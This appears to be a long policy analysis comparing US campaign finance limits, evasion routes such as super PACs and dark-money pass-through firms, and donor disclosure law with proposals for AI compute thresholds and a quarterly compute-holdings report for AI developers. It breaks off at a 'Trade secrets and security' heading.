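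The Roosevelt Institute's *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025) reports that US states that had to drop their limits on independent spending moved towards more pro-business policies than other states. This fits the Republican gains that Klumpp and colleagues found, since Republican legislators tend to favour such policies. However, the institute wants stricter rules, and one comparison between groups of states is not strong evidence. Limits on outside spending may affect policy when they change which party governs. The Brazilian caps didn't do that, and there is no good evidence that they changed policy in any other way.

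### Public trust

Most Americans who disapprove of Congress say that campaign money has corrupted it, according to research that Kalla and Broockman cite. But David Primo and Jeffrey Milyo found in *Campaign Finance and American Democracy* (2020) that state campaign finance laws had no meaningful effect on trust in government. They used surveys from states that had changed their laws at different times. One likely reason for the result is that few people know the rules, so they don't notice when the rules change.

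The Roosevelt Institute, by contrast, reports that faith in democracy fell in the states that *Citizens United* affected. Both findings could be true if people notice a surge in advertising more than a new law. But trust in government has fallen for many reasons, and it is hard to isolate the effect of one court ruling. The evidence that limits increase trust is weak, and a government that adopted them mainly for that reason would probably be disappointed.

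### Lessons for limits on other inputs

A limit on a resource can change who competes without changing what the winners do. In Brazil, a modest difference in the cap affected how many people ran and whether mayors kept their jobs, but schools and clinics did not noticeably improve. The election studies therefore support the kind of claim made by people who want to cap compute so that more companies can develop advanced AI. Expecting the cap to produce safer models or better AI laws requires further evidence, because the new competitors might behave just like the old ones.

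Even the effect on competition depends on what keeps newcomers out. In the mayoral example, the third candidate stayed out because the leaders' spending would have made hers ineffective, and she could run a useful campaign for R$14,000. An AI start-up may instead need several billion dollars of compute before it has a model anyone would pay for, and capping the largest developers would not remove that need. A cap would help more in markets where developers of small models can already find customers but lose them to bigger rivals.

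A limit's effect also depends on its design. Every candidate in a Brazilian town had the same cap, so it restrained those with the most money, but a compute allowance based on past use would leave the largest company as far ahead as before. A cap that most competitors never reach, like the present British limit, can't do much to change who competes.

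## How does restricted money find other routes, and would compute do the same?

Each time Congress has closed one route for large political gifts, donors have found another, although they have not redirected all of the money. AI developers would probably respond to compute rules in the same way. How much compute they could keep outside the rules would depend on what regulators counted, because a developer can change its accounts or training methods far more easily than it can hide a hundred thousand chips.

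### The hydraulic thesis

The best-known account of this pattern is *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), in which the law professors Issacharoff and Karlan compare political money to water, which "has to go somewhere". They start from reformers' own claim that money decides elections. If it does, people with money and something at stake will keep spending under any set of rules, through whichever legal route works best. A reformer who counts only the money that a new limit blocks will therefore overestimate its effect.

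They also think the new route may be worse than the old one. Candidates must face the voters, and a party that runs a dishonest campaign may lose votes at the next election. An outside group can close after election day and reopen under another name. Limits on gifts to candidates and parties can therefore shift more of the campaign to people whom voters can't punish.

Issacharoff and Karlan trace much of the trouble to *Buckley*'s distinction between giving and spending. Candidates can always use more money, but can take only a little from each donor. At the 2026 limit of $7,000 per donor, a candidate who wants $10 million needs at least 1,429 donors who give the maximum, while a super PAC can raise the same amount from one donor.

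### From soft money to super PACs

Soft money was the first large route around the federal contribution limits. The FEC had allowed it since the late 1970s, on the grounds that general party work also helped candidates for state office. By the FEC's count, the national parties raised about $86 million in soft money in the 1992 cycle, $262 million in 1996 and $495 million in 2000.

*Buckley* had opened a second route by accident. The Court wanted to protect ordinary discussion of public issues, so it read the law on independent spending as covering only advertisements with explicit words such as "vote for" or "defeat". An advertisement that attacked a candidate a week before the election but left out those words counted as discussion of an issue. A company or union could pay for it from its treasury and report nothing. A 1996 advertisement attacked a Montana candidate's private life, then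 told viewers to call him and say he should support family values. The Annenberg Public Policy Center estimated that groups spent around $150 million on issue advertising in the 1996 cycle and over $500 million in the 2000 cycle, though some of the advertisements really were about issues.

Some of the groups behind these advertisements were political organisations under section 527 of the tax code. They could take gifts of any size, and until 2000 they didn't have to name their donors. That year Congress required them to do so, but it didn't limit the size of the gifts. *Campaign Finance Reform* (2003), a law review article, cites a page where the advocacy group Public Citizen announced that the law had closed the loophole. After the 2002 act banned soft money, 527 groups active in federal elections raised over $400 million for the 2004 cycle, up from about $150 million two years earlier.

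Super PACs made most of these devices unnecessary, because they may use the explicit words and still take unlimited donations. According to OpenSecrets, independent spending by super PACs grew from $63 million in 2010 to $609 million in 2012 and about $2.7 billion in 2024. The Brennan Center, which favours stricter rules, estimated dark money in the 2024 federal races at $1.9 billion, including what nonprofits gave to super PACs.

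Donors who want to stay anonymous still use new organisations. A nonprofit only weeks old provided at least $26 million of the funding for a group of Democratic super PACs in the 2026 midterms, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). The watchdog group CREW alleges a similar arrangement in an Alaska Senate race in *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme* (2026).

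The 2002 act also barred federal officeholders from directing soft money. Campaign Legal Center (2026) argues in a complaint to the FEC that President Trump broke this rule by controlling MAGA Inc., a committee that has reportedly raised more than $400 million, nearly all of it in gifts of six or seven figures. Its main evidence is what he told reporters, including "This is my money that I control." These boasts don't prove who approves the spending, but if they are accurate, an officeholder again controls the kind of money that the act was meant to keep out of politicians' hands.

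### How much money gets through

The hydraulic thesis is better at predicting that new routes will appear than at predicting how much money will use them. The soft money ban cost the national parties nearly $500 million per election cycle, while 527 groups gained about $250 million. Even if every new dollar came from a former soft money donor, about half of the lost money did not move to the 527s. The parties made up the loss with capped gifts, which reformers could welcome. In 2004, helped by higher limits, they raised more in capped gifts than they had raised from all sources in 2000.

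Money also differs from water in that its owner can keep it. The Committee for Economic Development, a group of business executives, supported the soft money ban, and some executives complained that politicians pressed them for donations. A company that gave because it feared offending someone has no reason to look for another route once the law gives it an excuse to refuse.

The new routes can also be expensive. Federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest rates in the weeks before an election, while a super PAC pays whatever the station charges. If the station charges the super PAC three times as much, a donor has to give it $3 million to buy the airtime that the candidate could get for $1 million. The British evidence is consistent with this, since total spending fell when limits were lowered.

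Super PACs now spend more than five times what the parties raised in soft money in 2000. This doesn't settle the argument in favour of Issacharoff and Karlan, because donors gained this route when the courts removed the rules, not by finding a gap in them. On the other hand, people who wanted to spend the money brought the lawsuits, and a determined donor can pay for litigation.

Restricted money may not always find other routes. If contributions buy few votes in Congress, as Ansolabehere and colleagues found, many donors have little reason to spend heavily on getting around a limit. The pressure to get around limits should be greatest where a few people expect a large benefit from a particular policy, as with AI regulation.

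### The Delaware companies

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants little regulation of AI. By the spring it had raised about $125 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $100 million of that, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million.

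These donors are public, but the network may have hidden whom it paid. Campaign Legal Center (2026) describes the arrangement in a complaint it filed with the FEC in May. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. American Mission then paid 94% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid 97% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025. They list mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and have no websites and almost no other known clients. Yet on paper they supplied everything from television advertising to text messages, and Summit even received payments for banking fees.

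The two companies had received over $10.5 million by the time of the complaint. By late October they had received more than $30 million, most of the network's spending for the year, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

A super PAC must report whom it pays, but it generally doesn't have to list everyone a genuine contractor hires. Campaign Legal Center argues that these companies are extensions of the super PACs rather than genuine contractors, so the super PACs should report the firms that did the work. Leading the Future has said that its methods are legal. The FEC had too few members in October to act on the complaint, so nobody has ruled on it.

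The rules on coordination depend on knowing contractors' names. If one advertising firm works for both a candidate and a super PAC, it can pass the candidate's plans to the super PAC, and the FEC treats some uses of a shared contractor as coordination. Outsiders can't spot a shared contractor if its name isn't disclosed. The complaint doesn't show that this happened here.

Other campaigns have faced the same accusation. Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged in a lawsuit that President Trump's 2020 campaign committees had passed more than $750 million through firms linked to the campaign. Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026) makes the accusation against a super PAC less than three weeks old that had spent $2.4 million on Democratic primaries through two new companies.

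Restrictions set by donors can also fail to keep money out of elections. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a rival network that says it supports tighter regulation, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Such a condition applies only to the donated money, so a nonprofit that spends it on rent and salaries has more of its other money available for campaigns.

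### The same pressure on a compute rule

AI developers may try harder to avoid limits than political donors do, because a developer gets a product to sell, while a donor gets at best an uncertain favour. A company that spends as much on compute as OpenAI can also afford extensive legal and technical work to keep a costly rule from applying to a model. But many developers won't bother to avoid a rule that requires only a report.

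The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to dispute what counts toward it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

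Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for a fuller count:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including discarded runs.
2. Leave out resources that other people have released for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
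5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and the standards regularly.

The first principle is the most contentious. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, would not count discarded runs. Suppose a developer makes three full attempts at a model, each using 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and releases the best one. The Forum would count only the released run, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while Casper and colleagues would count all three, for a total of 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict AI rules, and the institute funds his two coauthors.

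The table pairs each main gap with a rule that could narrow it. Casper and colleagues propose all these rules except the one for moving abroad, which comes from the AI Act.

| Gap | Rule for compute | Nearest rule for campaign money |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting work between companies or training runs | Treat formal partners as one developer and add up all their runs | PACs under common control share one contribution limit |
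| Renting instead of owning | Count what a developer buys as well as what it runs itself | Coordinated spending by someone else counts as a contribution |
| Moving abroad | Cover every model on the domestic market, wherever the developer trained it | No close match |
| Training on another model's outputs | Count the compute that trained the other model | A gift through an intermediary counts as the original donor's |
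| Shifting compute from training to inference | Review regularly what the rule measures | The 2002 act extended the law to advertisements without the explicit words |

The rule on splitting would cover two companies with a contract to build a model together. It would also cover partners who publish a half-trained model and then treat it as a freely available resource, because a regulator could count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Companies that cooperate without a contract are harder to catch. Election law has struggled with the same problem, so the FEC's coordination test includes conduct without any formal agreement.

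The separate cost threshold helps with rented compute, because a developer that buys a service from another company may not know how many operations it used but does know what it paid. However, the price can understate the compute used when the seller is also an investor. If Microsoft or Amazon gave a developer half-price computing in return for shares, the recorded cost would fall by half even though the amount of compute stayed the same.

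Distillation, or training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, has already produced a misleading cost figure. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but this left out the cost of its more powerful R1 model, which helped train V3. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's closes this gap when one company makes both. If the student uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the teacher used 10^26, the total is 1.05 × 10^26.

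It is much harder when the teacher belongs to someone else. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer directly incurs through its purchases, which seems to mean the compute that produced the answers it bought and not the compute that trained the teacher. By the rough formula of two operations per parameter per token, ten billion tokens from a model with half a trillion parameters take

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 10^22 FLOP.

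That would add only 0.2% to the student's total. Counting all of the teacher's training would be no better, because everyone who bought the teacher's answers would then appear to be running a frontier project. A rule that also tested what the finished model could do would avoid having to choose between the two methods.

None of the seven principles counts the compute that customers use after a model's release. More inference can make up for less training, especially on problems where a computer can check the answer. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, then in ten independent attempts it will succeed at least once with a probability of

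1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

A developer could spend its next billion dollars on having a model make repeated attempts at problems instead of on a larger training run, and a training threshold would not count that computation. Similarly, issue advertisements in the 1990s influenced elections in much the same way as regulated campaign advertisements but fell outside the legal definition.

The AI Act's approach to foreign developers works as long as they want European customers. It has less influence over a company that trains a model elsewhere and uses it only for its own research. The threat of exclusion from a small country's market may not matter much to a large developer.

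An accounting rule can also create a loophole. Casper and colleagues exempt pure safety work so that developers won't have a reason to skimp on it, but the same training can make a model both safer and more useful. Developers would then want to classify as much of their work as possible as safety work. An auditor who understood the work well enough could use an itemised report to challenge that classification.

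### How a fixed threshold goes stale

A compute threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to avoid it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that puts the gain for language models at the equivalent of doubling the compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in

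9 × log₂ 10 ≈ 30 months.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, then by December 2026, 37 months later, a developer would need about 2^(37/9) ≈ 17 times less compute for a model of the same ability, or roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency from frontier developers, uses the same threshold and applies to models that used more than 10^26 operations.

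A threshold of 10^26 operations can miss models that advance the frontier. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that later ones would be much bigger, according to a note that Willison (2025) published. Nearly two years later, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

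Some of Anthropic's work may still fall under California's law, because the disclosure only covers "most" models and the largest may have used more compute, as a commenter points out under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The disclosure also gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show how many Claude models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, which is ten times lower. But a model can be among the most capable in the world and still fall below California's threshold.

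Anthropic proposes lowering the training-compute threshold. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish says the company called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

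David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He says the leading frontier models use about a hundred times as much, around 10^27, which could be right for the very largest, though most Claude models used far less. His worry about the future is reasonable. The training compute of notable models grew four- or fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and if that continues, ordinary companies will soon cross any fixed threshold. A condition based on a developer's size would protect the smallest of them, at least until they grew.

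A fixed threshold can therefore come to miss efficient new models that are dangerous while catching large ones that are years behind the frontier. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. These powers help only if the Commission learns about such a model.

Limiting a measure other than compute might not stop developers from shifting their efforts elsewhere. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan warns that a limit on this loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error, because pretraining loss doesn't cover it.

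### Where compute is harder to divert

The founders of the two Delaware companies created them in a day, whereas a large data centre takes a year or two to build and costs billions of dollars. A donor can send $10 million to a new nonprofit in seconds, and nobody keeps a list of where each dollar has been. AI chips are easier to trace because they come from a handful of designers and manufacturers, which know how many they have made and who bought them first. A regulator could start with those companies' sales records instead of relying on reports from thousands of users.

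Compute is also harder to save than money. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash shortly before the midterms and can spend it in 2028. A chip left idle for a year loses a year of work, and by then newer chips will outperform it. A developer therefore gains little from hiding chips unless it can also run them, which takes electricity, cooling and skilled staff.

These advantages apply to the hardware. They don't help much in tracking who uses it, since a rental contract can move a whole data centre's output from one company to another overnight. They help even less in measuring how many operations went into a particular model, which an outsider can't see by looking at the building. Rules based on the number of chips should therefore be harder to evade than rules based on training runs.

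Even chips become easier to hide as the amount that matters falls. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 29,000 chips 100 days:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 29,000.

That is less than 0.2% of the computing capacity that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and under a third of the number that smugglers may have shipped to China in 2024. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 2,900. backslashN raises this concern about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since Anthropic's figures suggest smaller clusters may be enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter replies that whether they are enough depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which nobody outside the leading laboratories knows.

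## Could donor-style disclosure work for AI resources?

A regular public report on who owns, rents and uses large amounts of compute would be practical and would probably face fewer legal obstacles than a cap. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require information about the safety and training of particular models, but not a report like this, so the public has to rely on estimates of how much compute each company controls. Campaign finance law offers a tested format for such a report, though few ordinary voters or customers would probably read it.

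### How donor disclosure works

A candidate for federal office must register after raising or spending more than $5,000. The candidate then has 15 days to name a campaign committee, which has 10 days to register (FEC, 2026). Most PACs must register after raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year. Committees that raise or spend more than $50,000 in a year must file their reports electronically.

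Each report gives the committee's cash, income, spending and debts. It must name a donor once that person's gifts exceed $200 in a calendar year, or in an election cycle for a candidate's committee. Someone who gives $50 at a time can therefore stay anonymous until the fifth gift. The FEC's *Individual contributions* lists the other details, including the donor's address, employer and occupation, the date and size of the gift, and a running total. Committees must also name most people and companies they pay more than $200, and give the purpose of the payment.

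The U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections* sets reporting deadlines that get shorter as an election approaches. In an election year, candidates for Congress file every quarter, usually within 15 days of the quarter's end, and again 12 days before the election, covering the period up to the 20th day before the vote. They must report any later gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. Anyone who makes independent expenditures of $1,000 or more in the final 20 days must report them within 24 hours. The FEC puts electronic reports online within a day and paper ones within two.

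The 48-hour rule for late gifts applies to candidates' committees but not to super PACs. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a super PAC 15 days before a general election. The super PAC must quickly report the advertisements it buys, but it may not have to name the donor until 30 days after the election, too late to inform voters' choices.

### What disclosure does for voters and enforcement

In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for making campaigns name their donors: the names help voters judge a candidate, publicity discourages corruption, and the records help officials catch people who break the rules.

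The evidence that donors' names help voters is mixed. The political scientist David Primo is sceptical in *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, a paper for Philanthropy Roundtable, which represents donors. In his own experiment, some people read voter guides and news articles about a ballot measure, while others read the same material with details of who had funded each side. The extra details didn't help readers identify which interest groups supported the measure. Primo also cites a 2023 study by Thomas Robinson, who found that voters took little notice of donors' identities when they had other obvious information, such as a candidate's party.

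Other experiments found larger effects. People thought less of an attack advertisement when it listed the five largest donors to the group behind it. In another survey, people rated a primary candidate about nine points lower when they learned that groups with anonymous donors supported her, even though they also had information about her policies.

These experiments test what voters learn directly, so they may miss much of disclosure's benefit. Few voters read FEC reports, but journalists, watchdog groups and opposing campaigns do, and voters hear what they find. Campaign Legal Center used committees' reports to identify the two Delaware companies that received most of an AI industry network's spending. Primo's subjects could learn from articles who was on which side, but a reporter may need donor records to write such an article.

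There is better evidence that voters punish candidates who break the rules. In 1976 the FEC audited the campaign finances of a random 10% of House members. According to the USC Price School, 43% had violations, including hidden records and illegal contributions, and those incumbents lost between 7.75% and 14.5% in vote share at the next election. The researchers explain in Good Authority that because the audits were random, members who weren't audited probably broke the rules just as often, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of exposing a violation. But 10% of the House is about 44 members, of whom about 19 would have had violations, so the size of the penalty is uncertain.

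The audits ended after senior members with violations objected, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission*. The audit results suggest that a disclosure law needs someone to check the reports, because politicians can file them and still hide a good deal.

### What it costs donors

Donors give up some privacy, and many dislike this. Almost 60% of people in a survey that Primo cites said they would think twice about giving to a ballot campaign if it had to disclose their personal information. But people's actual behaviour seems to change much less. Wood and Spencer studied 175,000 contributions to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008, comparing 14 states that strengthened their disclosure rules with five that didn't. They found that donors stopped giving only "to a very small degree", according to the Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure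 Chill Campaign Contributions?*

Disclosure can seriously harm people with unpopular views even when its average effect is small. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the state could not have it. The NAACP's membership in the South had fallen from 128,716 in 1955 to 79,677 in 1957, a drop of 38%. Primo thinks demands for members' names almost certainly caused part of the decline, though members also faced violence and threats to their jobs.

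A company that rents 300,000 chips has a much weaker claim to this kind of protection than a donor whose home might be attacked. Its best objections are that a report would reveal trade secrets or make its data centres less secure.

### What AI developers must report now

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a report on compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Developers must also keep technical documents, including records of the model's training compute, training time and energy use, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Openly released models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The public gets a summary of each model's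 training data but has no right to see the compute figures.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use compute to define which developers they cover, but neither is mainly about who holds compute. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments and report serious safety incidents to the state. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes its requirements as similar.

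The US government once planned to collect reports much more like a campaign committee's. President Biden's 2023 order covered large computing clusters as well as large training runs, and told companies to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at 10^15 each. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect this information every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

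The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bring back some federal reporting. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, developers would have to explain where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users. The public would learn little more about who holds compute.

Securities law has produced more information about AI companies' resources than any AI law. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its finances and main risks. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus therefore disclosed its hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments and its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But these rules exist to inform investors, so they require companies to report dollars rather than chips. A large company can also combine its AI laboratory's costs with other spending, and Google's investors can't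 tell from its accounts how many chips Google DeepMind uses.

AI companies voluntarily disclose little about the computing power they use to train models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

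### Should the law cover models or companies?

Most of these AI laws apply once a model's training compute passes a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives good reasons for this. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. The article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, since compute is only a rough guide to a model's risk.

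*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes regulating AI companies rather than their individual products. Its sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper compares AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a mistake in one part of a bank can make a safe product elsewhere in it risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

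They argue, in part, that training compute will become harder to define. If models learn continuously after their release, for example, everyday use might count as training. A developer might also use a large model to invent a more efficient design, then train a second model that falls below the threshold. The law would have to specify whether some of the first model's compute counts towards the second model's total. They think dangerous abilities would be an even worse trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

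Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or hundreds of small models might together do what one large model can. A law that applied only to models above a threshold could miss both.

However, a spending trigger can miss a company that a compute trigger would catch. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 70 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that comes to

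70 million × $2 = $140 million.

A company could pay for this run and several more for less than $1 billion. The sample rule also covers only work with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human abilities across many subjects, and a company's lawyers could argue about which work qualifies.

The company is the right unit for a report on concentration, because the compute behind one model doesn't show how many other models its developer is training or how many chips it rents to competitors. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is designed for safety rules, and it might leave out a cloud company that owns many chips but does little research. A report on compute would have to cover large chip owners as well as large developers.

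### When may the government compel disclosure?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply different tests to laws that require the disclosure of donors than to laws that require companies to publish facts about their business.

Courts review donor disclosure rules under a test called exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important interest. The Supreme Court found in *Buckley* that campaign disclosure met this standard, but it made the test harder to pass in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give the state the names of their largest donors so that officials could look for fraud. The Court struck this down because it wasn't narrowly tailored to that purpose. The state seldom used the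 names to start an investigation, and the Court held that "mere administrative convenience" didn't justify collecting them from every charity.

California had promised to keep the donors' names confidential but accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms on its website. The case suggests that a government can't assume a reporting requirement is lawful just because only officials will read the reports. Any agency that collects data on compute should be able to explain how it will use each item.

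Whether a disclosure rule for companies survives in court depends largely on how a judge classifies the disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the possible tests. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case, a rule on such speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't too burdensome.

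Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses, but they have become less willing to do so. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law requiring notices in pregnancy centres that oppose abortion, because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019. In 2024, however, it blocked a law that made social media companies report how they dealt with subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts have also blocked cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk.

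### xAI's challenge to California

The most important AI case so far concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

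In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his decision at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has mostly used the more lenient *Zauderer* test for misleading advertisements.

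The judge thought xAI still had a "distinct possibility" of winning once there was more evidence on whether consumers would find the summaries useful. The trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

xAI appealed. It argues that California has shown only "consumer curiosity", which isn't a sufficient reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine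 other AI disclosure laws.

A requirement to report compute would be easier to defend than AB 2013 in some respects. The number of chips a company rents is a fact it can state without taking sides in a political argument. But Judge Bernal's reasoning depends on consumers, and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot by how many chips its developer has. The government would need another interest, such as protecting competition or helping business customers judge whether a supplier is dependable. The Open Markets Institute, which supports AB 2013, argues that even disclosures about training data can help reveal market concentration.

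Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, and to connect the facts to a company's products. On their advice, a form could ask how many H100-equivalents a company rents from Microsoft, but it should not ask whether the company thinks Microsoft has too much power.

### A quarterly compute report

A compute report could borrow much of its structure from the FEC's forms. Suppose that it covers any company that, together with its affiliates, meets at least one of these conditions:

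- it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development;
- it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP;
- it owns or rents more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The last figure is about 0.5% of all computing capacity chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. These thresholds are only a starting point, but they would cover the hyperscalers and all five leading developers while leaving out nearly every start-up and university.

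| Item | Nearest item in a campaign report | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Committee's name and treasurer | Affiliates and largest shareholders | Private agreements that give others a say |
| Compute owned and compute rented | Cash on hand | Each total, to the nearest 100,000 H100-equivalents | Chip types and locations |
| Suppliers and customers of more than 50,000 H100-equivalents | Donors above $200 | Names and rounded amounts | Exact amounts, prices and contract terms |
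| Use of compute | Purpose of payments | Yearly shares for research, training, inference and rental | Quarterly shares |
| Training runs above 10^25 FLOP | Independent expenditures | Compute used for released models | Compute and dates for all runs |
| Investments from suppliers | Loans | Total from each supplier | Discounts and other conditions |

Companies would file within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the regulator would publish its part three months later. Large deals would have a shorter deadline, as late campaign contributions do. If one contract covered more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, both companies would have to report it within two weeks. Anthropic's agreement to rent about 300,000 from SpaceX would have exceeded that threshold.

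Requiring both developers and cloud companies to report rented chips would help the regulator catch errors. Suppose a developer reports renting 400,000 H100-equivalents from a cloud company, but the company reports renting it only 300,000. At least one of the reports is wrong. Campaign reports allow a similar check, because a gift from one committee to another should appear in both committees' reports. The regulator would have to keep owned and rented compute separate, or it would count the same chips twice.

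The public could also use the report to see how much a developer depends on each supplier. In this example the three shares are 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%, so the HHI for the developer's supply is

50² + 33.3² + 16.7² ≈ 3,890.

The developer is about as dependent as it would be with two or three equal-sized suppliers. Nobody can reliably calculate this dependence for most developers today.

### Trade secrets and security

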